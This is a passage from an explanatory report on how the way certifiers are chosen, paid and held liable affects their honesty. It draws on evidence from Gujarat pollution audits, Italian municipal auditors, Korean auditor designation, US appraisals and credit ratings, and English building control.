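Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have needed an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, plants, auditors and the board all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable, and the board gave them little more than a formal review.

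Audits were also too cheap for auditors to be taking all the measurements, and a plant that had agreed the result in advance did not need them. The travel, sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 on average, and some reportedly paid as little as 10,000 (about $200).

The researchers and the board took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

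1. A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

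Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules. There, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The change is easy to see in the readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant:

| Plants | Readings just below the limit, according to auditors | Readings just below the limit, according to back-checks |
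|---|---|---|
| Chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Assigned auditors still reported too many results in this range, so the new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's own inspectors found such a plant, the board threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

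The size of the average fall depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

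### Why the same auditors reported differently

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new ones. The difference therefore can't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

The new rules changed what an auditor could gain from a favourable report. Under the old rules, a plant owner who disliked a report could hire another auditor the following year. An assigned auditor's fee and chance of more work didn't depend on the owner's opinion, and a back-check might expose a false reading.

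The higher fee can't explain the change by itself. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old market price. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have taken the new fee of 45,000 rupees and invented the readings.

Each part of the package probably needed the others. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning work despite the occasional back-check. If auditors were assigned by lottery but nobody checked their readings, the plant could bribe the auditor, or the auditor could save money by not measuring anything. An assigned auditor also can't do honest work for a fee that doesn't cover its costs.

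The experiment was too small to test the parts of the package separately, so it gives only hints about what each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But every auditor got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for assignment alone.

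### What Gujarat did next

The pollution board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research. The revised scheme followed on 23 January 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment and accuracy checks, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement from J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. Gujarat therefore adopted at least two of the four parts.

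There is much less evidence on how the permanent scheme has worked, and it is not encouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national audit office (CAG), examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019, including audits of power stations and refineries. Only six calculated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. Some of the audits' air readings didn't match the board's own inspection reports or the plants' continuous monitors. The audits also remained secret, so outsiders couldn't look for such discrepancies.

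The state government replied that the legal limits apply to the concentration of a pollutant, not the total amount. That answers part of the criticism but doesn't explain the mismatched readings. The mismatches don't prove that auditors were favouring plants, though, because emissions vary from day to day and CAG doesn't say whether the auditors' figures were usually lower.

The board also had fewer people to run the scheme. The state abolished 223 of its 728 posts in 2018, while permits under the main pollution laws rose from 21,010 in 2008 to 73,527 in 2020. Under the old system, the board did not have to choose auditors. Once a regulator takes over that job, audit quality depends on whether it has the staff to assign auditors sensibly and check their work.

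### Italian auditors drawn by lot

Italy had just created a market in which the audited party doesn't hire its auditor directly when Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of none. Every Italian municipality needs an outside accountant to certify its budget. Until 2012, the local council, where the mayor has a majority, appointed this auditor for three years and could renew the appointment once. The national government, worried about local debts during the European debt crisis, replaced these appointments with a lottery.

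A local office of the interior ministry now draws three names by computer for each post. The municipality has to take the first, unless that person refuses or is ineligible, for example because they recently served on the council. About 20% of the auditors drawn first refused, mostly because they lived too far away, but fewer than 3% of municipalities needed a second draw.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. Each one entered the lottery only when its auditor's term ran out, so some switched in December 2012 and others not until 2015. Those dates depended on when earlier terms had happened to begin, which mayors couldn't change, so the municipalities still waiting to switch are a good comparison group for those that had already switched.

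The lottery broke up many close relationships. The share of auditors living in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to below 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to about 1%. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surplus by 8%. They did this by raising over 20% more in property tax, without cutting spending. The extra money came from taxing more property, not from higher rates, and the effect was larger where more buildings had gone undeclared. Mayors had apparently been tolerating tax evasion by voters, and the new auditors made that harder.

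This is better evidence on assignment than Gujarat's, because the auditors' duties and the national rules on their pay stayed the same, and the reform added no back-checks. But besides changing who appointed the auditors, it ended reappointments, set minimum levels of experience and brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the pool.

Vannutelli tried to separate these effects. In municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people, where newcomers were eligible, most of the improvement came from places that drew a newcomer. But finances also improved in larger municipalities, which could draw only people who had been municipal auditors before, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The effect was also stronger where the last auditor the mayor had chosen was in a first term and could still hope for a second, as we would expect if auditors had been lenient to keep the job.

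#### Expertise, effort and politics

The municipal data also provide evidence on the worry about poor matching. The improvement was concentrated where the drawn auditor lived at least an hour away, so in this setting distance helped more than local knowledge, such as knowing which buildings are missing from the tax register. But Vannutelli reports in a newer summary of the research that the effects grew with the auditor's expertise. Italy's rules take expertise into account by requiring municipalities with more than 15,000 people to draw only from accountants with at least ten years' experience and two earlier municipal appointments.

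Auditors also showed no sign of slackening once appointed. The improvement appeared as soon as the auditor chosen by lottery arrived and stayed about the same for the full three years. Municipalities still waiting for the lottery also improved if a neighbour had already switched, by about 60% as much. They may have started preparing for a stricter auditor, in which case comparing the two groups understates the lottery's full effect.

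These outcomes are what the national government wanted, which isn't quite the same as accurate auditing. Nobody repeated the auditors' work to check their judgements, and a needlessly harsh auditor could also push a town to repay debt faster. The link with undeclared buildings makes needless harshness less likely to be the main explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A lottery is harder for mayors to influence than an official with discretion, so they had reason to oppose the lottery itself. In December 2019, large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee. Regions with special autonomy had introduced weaker versions of the lottery in 2016. In Friuli Venezia Giulia, a municipality can choose among the names drawn. In Sicily, the city council carries out the draw, which Vannutelli says makes abuse easier.

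### South Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea is the main example of assignment for large companies. Its regulators have assigned auditors to problem companies since 1991, according to *New Auditors' Decisions for Released Firms from the Mandatory Auditor Designation Rule*. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors assigned under this early policy didn't work longer hours or issue more critical opinions than other auditors. Their clients were no less likely to make questionable accounting adjustments or to report profits that only just met a target.

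However, Chung's *Selective mandatory auditor rotation and audit quality* found that companies likely to face designation made fewer such adjustments after the law passed. The threat of a new auditor may therefore have improved accounts before any auditor arrived. Both results are hard to interpret because regulators picked companies they already suspected, which would probably have had worse accounts than others under any auditor.

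A newer system assigns auditors by the calendar instead, and it took effect for the 2020 financial year. Asia Economy's *Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance* (2025) explains that a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, after which the authorities choose one for the next three. A company no longer has to be in trouble to get an assigned auditor, which makes for a fairer comparison. The studies still disagree:

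- Kim and Kim found that designation went with better financial reporting, judged mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits to look steadier than they were.
- *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the first three years, found that audit quality fell on average after designation. It improved where the company's previous auditor had been in place for at least six years.
- *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, which followed companies beyond the designated period, found that audit quality fell again once they could choose for themselves.

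These results may differ because an assigned auditor is more independent but has to learn the business from scratch. The gain in independence may outweigh the lost knowledge if the old auditor had stayed for many years, but there may be little to gain if the old auditor was recent. Some of the fall in quality may therefore come from changing auditors at all, whoever chooses the new one. That would also explain why the third study found no significant difference between companies that changed auditors because designation had ended and those that changed for other reasons.

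Korea's accounting association says audit quality improved under the designation system. According to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, companies reply that their accounts improved in the year before designation, because the old auditor knew a successor might soon inspect its work. If they are right, requiring companies to change auditors would bring the same improvement while letting them choose the new auditor. The evidence that quality fell after designation ended counts somewhat against this, because those companies could also expect to change auditors again.

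#### Fees and complaints

Both sides accept that designation has made audits longer and more expensive. Some of the extra money pays for extra work, which underfunded audits need. But a company that can't switch auditors is also in a weak position to bargain. Lee's *Measures to Improve Audit Quality to Be Prepared* reports that in 2020 Son Byung-du, then vice-chairman of the Financial Services Commission, said critics accused auditors of enjoying the higher fees while neglecting quality. Gujarat's experiment limited this problem by fixing the fee and paying more for accuracy.

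Companies have also complained about unreasonable demands for documents and disputes between their old and new auditors. Foreign investment banks, pension funds and rating agencies were more favourable in meetings with the regulator, saying that the system made up for weak corporate governance in Korea, according to Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*. This difference is unsurprising, since investors benefit from a stricter audit while the company has to work with the auditor.

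When the first companies left designation in 2023, large accounting firms began undercutting one another to win them, Herald Business reports. Audit firms now complain that the price war is harming quality. So Korea's system seems to suspend competition for clients for three years without changing how auditors behave afterwards.

The government has eased the system for some companies and plans to extend it to others. Since May 2025, companies with excellent audit governance can apply to postpone designation by three years, which gives them nine years of free choice. Even so, the number of companies with a designated auditor rose for the third year in a row in 2025, to 1,971, according to 박 (2026), in *지난해 감사인 지정회사 1971곳…3년 연속 증가*. Only 525 of these were designated under the calendar system. The rest were designated for a specific reason, such as plans to list on the stock exchange, weak finances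 or failure to appoint an auditor. Under a February 2026 plan, designation would also cover large unlisted companies that had suffered embezzlement or repeated changes of their main shareholder.

In July 2026 the Financial Services Commission proposed letting medium-sized accounting firms with top quality scores audit large listed companies under the scheme. Only the major firms had been eligible for that work, and their share was fairly safe whether or not they did it well. Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality to Be Allowed to Audit* reports that major firms would also have to set up quality committees with a majority of outside members. If the quality scores are reliable, the change would make firms compete again, but to satisfy the regulator instead of the client.

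Before the calendar system became law, the leading proposal was to let each company nominate three audit firms and have the regulator pick one. This would avoid the worst mismatches. But a company could nominate three lenient firms, and each firm would still have a reason to please the company to get on its next list.

### Home appraisals in the United States

In the American mortgage market, regulators took the choice of appraiser away from only some people inside a firm. A lender needs an appraiser to confirm that a house is worth enough to secure the loan. Loan officers and mortgage brokers often earn a commission only if the loan goes ahead, which gave them a reason to pick appraisers who would support the agreed price. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, sued the appraisal company eAppraiseIT, alleging that it had given in to pressure from the bank Washington Mutual over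 which appraisers to use.

Cuomo then reached an agreement with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages. From May 2009, the two companies would buy a loan only if the lender had followed the Home Valuation Code of Conduct. The code barred brokers and loan production staff from choosing the appraiser or trying to influence the valuation. A lender could still use its own appraisers or hire an outside management company to choose appraisers, provided that the appraisers were independent of the people making loans.

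Ding and Nakamura, in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes* (2016), found that the code made inflated valuations less likely and appraisals below the agreed price more common. The code also made mortgages harder to get during the housing slump. This was partly intended, because lenders should be wary of lending against an inflated price. But when few houses are selling and many of those are foreclosures, an appraiser can easily undervalue a sound home, and the buyer may lose it.

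Many lenders turned to appraisal management companies, which kept part of the fee. Appraisers complained that they earned much less per job and that the companies sent inexperienced appraisers to areas they didn't know. The objection about poor matching is stronger here than in Italy, because an appraiser needs to know what similar houses nearby have sold for. The management companies also had to please lenders to win their business, so some of the commercial pressure may have moved to them. Federal rules under the Dodd-Frank Act later replaced the code. They kept the separation between lending and appraisal and added a requirement to pay appraisers customary and reasonable fees.

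### Building control in England

England went further for its tallest residential buildings and replaced a competitive market in building inspection with a single public regulator. Since the mid-1980s, developers had been able to choose either the local council or a private approved inspector to check that their work met the safety rules.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people after spreading through combustible cladding added during a refurbishment. Judith Hackitt's official 2018 review of building safety described a race to the bottom in the construction industry and recommended that developers of high-rise housing no longer choose who checks their work.

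The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found that the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building control, had failed to keep its regulatory work free of commercial pressure. The council had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings. The inquiry also criticised the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, for failing to manage the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously.

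Grenfell itself is a less straightforward case, because the local council owned the tower and its own building control department approved the refurbishment. The inquiry found that the department had failed to scrutinise the design and materials properly, and the officer responsible was badly overworked. A private inspector's wish for repeat business can't explain that failure. But the inquiry concluded that competition with private inspectors gave councils a similar conflict of interest, since they also had to attract work. It called for an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should carry out building control, and the government set one up in 2025.

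Since October 2023, the Building Safety Regulator has been the building control authority for higher-risk buildings in England. These are mainly residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A developer needs its approval before starting work and again before anyone moves in, and can't seek a faster or more lenient decision from another body.

The main complaint has been delay. The regulator was meant to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but by 2025 decisions often took around nine months. Builders said this was holding up badly needed homes and the removal of dangerous cladding. The regulator answered that many applications failed to show how the building would meet the rules. That is plausible, since developers used to a more accommodating system may well have sent in incomplete designs. But the regulator also had too few specialists, and had to assemble a team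 of inspectors, engineers and fire experts for each project.

In June 2025 the government announced new leadership for the regulator and a new unit to handle applications for new buildings in-house. In January 2026 it moved the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive into a separate body, as a step towards a single regulator for construction. None of these changes let developers choose their certifier again. But a regulator under strong pressure to approve homes faster could also become lenient, so someone needs to check the buildings it approves as well as how quickly it decides.

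*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) raises the same concern about delay if a public body appoints private auditors for AI developers, because the extra bureaucracy could limit how many audits get done. It also notes that an assigned auditor can still have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer other services. Italy's lottery caused no comparable bottleneck, probably because it drew from a large pool of qualified accountants and left the work to them. The English delays are therefore stronger evidence against replacing many certifiers with one than against taking the choice away from developers.

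### The plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks from choosing which agency first rated their structured securities. Under Senator Al Franken's plan, a new board made up mostly of investor representatives would have assigned an agency to each security. The board could have used a lottery or a rotation, or given more work to agencies with better records. The bank would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings, but investors could have compared these with one from an agency the bank hadn't picked.

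This would have directly addressed the problem Farhi and colleagues identified, which is that certifiers hide bad news because sellers choose them, regardless of who pays. It would also have stopped bankers from threatening to take a deal to another agency.

Congress weakened the plan before passing the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939F required the SEC to study the problem for two years and then set up the Senate's system, unless it decided another system would serve investors better. The SEC's staff published their report in December 2012, recommending a public discussion rather than proposing a rule. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but didn't create an assignment system afterward.

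Opponents had raised several objections. Investors might treat an assigned rating as officially approved and rely on it even more, while another part of the same law directed regulators to stop relying on ratings. Agencies with a guaranteed share of the work might put less effort into it. A board that decided who got the work would become an obvious target for lobbying, and agencies that lost business might challenge it in court.

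The objection about effort is the most serious, because nobody can back-check a bond rating as the engineering colleges back-checked factory emissions in Gujarat. The board could have rewarded agencies for accuracy, but it might have had to wait years for enough defaults to tell careful agencies from lazy ones. A pure lottery would have stopped agencies from competing through leniency but given them little reason to do careful analysis.

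The other objections are weaker. Under a lottery, a board has little discretion to lobby over, and Italy shows that a government can run one for thousands of appointments. Investors already relied heavily on ratings when banks chose the agencies, so it isn't clear that assignment would have made them more trusting.

The SEC already had a milder rule. Since 2010, it has required a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security to make the same information available to other agencies, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. An independent agency could in principle use the information to expose an inflated rating, but nobody pays it for the work, and agencies have published very few unsolicited ratings.

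## Changing who pays and who is liable

Governments are often reluctant to take the choice of certifier away from firms by assigning one. They can instead let firms choose but change what a certifier gains or loses from its report. Investors or a regulator could pay the fee, and the certifier could be liable for losses its mistakes cause.

### When S&P began charging issuers

American rating agencies first earned their money from investors. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that a bond's yield rose if its grade was lower than its price had implied. No regulation used the grades, so investors must have valued Moody's opinion itself.

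The agencies began charging issuers in the 1970s, partly because photocopiers let investors share reports without paying for them. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years one agency charged issuers and the other charged investors.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase cut yields by about 0.10 of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or about $222,000 in 2010 money.

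This is the clearest evidence on payment, because it compares S&P's ratings before and after the change in who paid, with Moody's as a benchmark. A general shift in credit conditions would have moved Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality, and a change in its methods around the same time wouldn't obviously favour those bonds. The comparison doesn't show which agency was more accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh while investors were paying.

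### Agencies that still charge investors

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were more stable, but Moody's was slower to identify firms at risk of default, even after allowing for its reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also had higher accuracy ratios. An accuracy ratio is 1 if every firm that defaulted had a worse rating than every firm that survived, and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance.

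Ratings from Rapid Ratings and Moody's may differ because of the firms' methods rather than who pays them. Rapid Ratings relies on a statistical model of companies' accounts, while Moody's uses analysts and committees, so their ratings would probably differ even if both firms were paid the same way.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charged investors, and found no general advantage for either payment model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, so something other than who pays must explain the difference between them. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

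S&P may be strict partly because of Egan-Jones. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) studied firms that S&P was already rating when Egan-Jones began to cover them. The sample included 588 such firms between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study. Xia compared S&P's ratings with each firm's probability of default, estimated with a standard model. After Egan-Jones began covering a firm, S&P's ratings were about three times as responsive to that probability. Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the three days around each announcement.

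Egan-Jones may have chosen firms that its subscribers were already worried about, and S&P could have been watching those firms more closely anyway. But S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had just been copying a better-informed rival, it should have followed the higher ratings too. Xia attributes the pattern to S&P's fear for its reputation if another agency warned of a problem it had missed.

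S&P may also have had better information. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firm. On either explanation, investors who had never paid Egan-Jones benefited from its work.

### Why too few investors pay

An agency can't charge for benefits that reach people who don't subscribe. Suppose analysing a bond costs $50,000 and 100 funds would each gain $2,000 from the result, or $200,000 in total. If 80 of the funds can learn the result from a leaked report or from price movements, the other 20 will pay at most $40,000. That is too little to cover the cost, so nobody does the analysis. Charging the issuer avoids this problem, because the issuer pays once and gets a lower yield from every buyer.

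In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings than issuer-paid agencies, but free-riding helps stop them from taking over the market. Issuer-paid agencies continue to rate the same borrowers, so much of the work is duplicated, and the model implies that society would be better off without the second set of ratings. That conclusion probably depends on how much an investor-paid agency improves its rivals' work, and Xia estimates that the improvement is large.

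### What paying investors want

An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating. An investor who already owns the bond may prefer an inflated rating, because a downgrade lowers the price and can force some institutions to sell. An investor who has bet against the bond wants a downgrade.

In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application for official recognition. The firm had claimed not to know whether its subscribers would gain or lose if particular securities rose. But its staff knew some clients' positions, and Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, received this information at least three times. This gave him an opportunity to bias ratings, but it doesn't show that he did.

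Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether such knowledge matters in an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Graduate business students acted as rating analysts and received the output of a rating model for two companies. They gave higher ratings when an important client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Professional analysts might be less biased than the students because they have reputations to protect, but they might also be more biased because they have fees to lose.

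Capital rules give insurers a more lasting reason to want generous ratings, especially on bonds with high yields. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, looked for such generosity in Egan-Jones's ratings of corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015. Among otherwise similar bonds, those in the top quarter by yield were the most likely to get a better rating. Investors demand higher yields on riskier bonds, so one would normally expect the opposite. Moody's ratings didn't show the pattern.

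The effect was stronger near the line between investment grade and junk. Fazeli adds in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) that it was also stronger for the kinds of bond insurers traditionally buy. This pattern is what catering to insurers would produce, and it resembles the evidence on private ratings at life insurers. But Egan-Jones might sincerely have thought the market was too pessimistic about these bonds, and only their later defaults could show whether it was right.

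### Letting a regulator pay

A compulsory levy deals with free-riding because nobody can opt out. A public body collects the money from all issuers or investors and pays the certifier itself, as the central pool did in Gujarat. No client can then withhold the fee after a bad result. The public body still has to choose a certifier and decide what consequences the certifier's findings have for firms.

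American insurance regulators tried something close to this for mortgage securities. Through the NAIC, they bought estimates of expected losses from two investment managers, PIMCO for home loans from 2009 and BlackRock for commercial property loans from 2010. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) followed the results until 2015.

Both managers invested in such securities themselves, so they too had possible conflicts of interest. Becker and colleagues checked whether the estimates were related to what the two managers held or traded, and found nothing unusual. The estimates also tracked market prices fairly well, with correlations of about 0.8. They implied an average value of 86 cents per dollar of face value, compared with a market price of 81 cents. The gap arose partly because the measure did not include missed interest payments.

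The trouble came from the way regulators used the estimates. Roughly, the new rule was:

capital required = expected loss − the amount the insurer has already written off

If PIMCO expects a security to lose 12% of its face value, and an insurer already carries it at 90% of face value, the insurer needs capital of only about 2%. After the crisis, insurers had written down most of their mortgage securities by about as much as the expected loss, so the requirement was close to zero. Capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected, but this rule required almost no capital for them.

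By 2010 the change had saved insurers more than $18 billion of capital compared with the old rating-based rule. They became less likely to sell mortgage securities after a downgrade, but there was no similar change for other bonds. Junk securities grew from 22% of their rated mortgage holdings in 2009 to 34% in 2015, but stayed at about 5% of their other holdings.

Regulators had a reason to grant relief. The old rule would have quadrupled capital requirements for these securities in 2009, which could have forced insurers to sell at very low prices. But that doesn't explain why the relief also covered securities that insurers bought later. Large life insurers gained the most, and Becker and colleagues think these insurers' political influence may have played a part. So this arrangement seems to have kept the assessors honest without shielding the regulator that hired them from pressure.

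### Making rating agencies liable

Before 2010, American rating agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or had recklessly ignored whether it was true. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, they needed only to allege that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The act also made it easier for the SEC to impose penalties.

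These penalties fall almost entirely on ratings that turn out to be too high. Investors may sue if a company with an investment-grade rating defaults, but hardly anyone except the company complains if one with a junk rating survives. An agency can therefore protect itself by rating everyone a little lower, which might be called defensive strictness.

Suppose investment grade ought to mean a default risk below 1%, and that refusing the grade costs an agency $300,000 in lost business. These are invented figures:

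| Damages if an investment-grade borrower defaults | Highest default risk at which the agency still gives the grade |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 3% |
| $30 million | 1% |
| $60 million | 0.5% |

Damages of $30 million exactly offset the client's pressure. If damages are $60 million, sound borrowers with a risk between 0.5% and 1% get junk ratings. No court could find the right figure for every case, because the amount of business at stake differs from client to client.

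Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, looked for this effect in 26,625 rating announcements on American companies outside finance, from January 2006 to May 2012. After the Act passed in July 2010, a bond's odds of being rated junk were 19% higher than a comparable bond's had been before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 84% higher.

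Investors also reacted less to downgrades after the Act. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Reactions to bond upgrades hardly changed. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that investors learned less from a downgrade because agencies had begun to downgrade companies partly to protect themselves.

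The lower ratings were concentrated in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Becker and Milbourn had argued that S&P and Moody's had the most profit to protect in those industries. If the Act had mainly corrected inflated ratings, ratings should have fallen most where Fitch had a large share.

The measure of false warnings is crude. Few junk bonds default within a year, so even a fair junk rating usually counts as a false warning. The result therefore adds less to the finding about lower ratings than it seems to, although it held when Dimitrov and colleagues allowed two years for a default and counted only ratings of B-plus or below. Without controls for companies' finances, false warnings became less common after the Act, because the economy was recovering.

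A lower rating can also harm the company that receives it. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating.

### Later evidence on Dodd-Frank

Most later studies are more favourable to the Act. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2016), deHaan used a wider range of tests to compare ratings from before the crisis with those from July 2009 to 2013. Corporate ratings had mostly stayed as accurate or become more so, but lenders relied on them less when setting loan terms. deHaan attributes this to the failure of mortgage ratings, which damaged the agencies' reputation. That damage would also make investors react less to a downgrade, even a well-founded one. Lenders' use of ratings fell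 less for Fitch, which had attracted less of the blame.

The choice of starting point matters too. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied 1,180 downgrades between 2003 and 2014. They separated the crisis from the years before it and found that bond prices reacted most to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in their "before" period, so some decline afterwards is unsurprising, although they did control for the state of the economy.

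After Dodd-Frank, downgrades moved the bond prices of simple companies by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more than in the calm years before the crisis. The effect did not change significantly for complex companies, such as banks or firms with many lines of business. This fits the model of Opp, Opp and Harris, in which an agency collects information only if the cost is low enough.

Part of the improvement may have come from a smaller regulatory licence rather than from liability, because the same Act began to remove ratings from federal rules. The gains came mainly from bonds that insurers and mutual funds owned little of, and those investors still had rules or mandates that depended on ratings.

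Other work suggests that agencies became more careful in some decisions after the Dodd–Frank Act. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) finds that they waited for more quarters of good accounts before upgrading a company, and were less likely to reverse the upgrade later. Downgrades hardly changed. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) finds that ratings relied more on companies' accounts and predicted defaults better. The greater caution wasn't universal, since *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) finds that S&P's ratings of American state governments rose after the Act.

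Together, these studies make it unlikely that liability ruined corporate ratings, though it is still reasonable to argue that liability made them slightly too strict for some companies.

Heavier liability can also make certifiers withdraw. Another part of Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in a security's registration documents. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, and the market for new asset-backed securities froze. The SEC then suspended its requirement that the documents for those securities disclose ratings.

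Certifiers who face liability may pass the cost on to their clients. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) models a market in which every company must have an audit and competition leaves auditors with no spare profit. In this model, fines on auditors raise fees for all clients without making reports more accurate, whereas penalties on managers who lie do discourage lying. However, the model takes the quality of each auditor's testing as given, so it rules out more careful work, the main benefit that supporters of liability hope for.

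### An insurer that hires the auditor

Fire insurers once had good reason to pay for honest product tests because they covered fire losses. Xu and colleagues describe how a group of insurers financed Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing body, for its first few decades and used its findings to price their policies. The laboratory separated from the insurers in 1935 and has charged manufacturers since. Manufacturers apparently have not gained control of it, perhaps because it had so few rivals.

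Ronen (2006), in *A proposed corporate governance reform*, wanted to apply the insurers' incentive to company accounts. Under this plan, called financial statement insurance, a company would buy cover for its investors against losses from false accounts. Adding details from Z/Yen's *Put Your Money Where Your Audit Is* and from CFO magazine, it would work like this:

1. An insurer assesses the company and offers a maximum amount of cover at a stated premium.
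2. Shareholders vote on how much to buy, and the company publishes the cover and the premium.
3. The insurer chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
4. If the auditor objects to the accounts, the insurer withholds the cover until the company accepts new terms.
5. If the accounts later prove false, the insurer compensates investors up to the limit.

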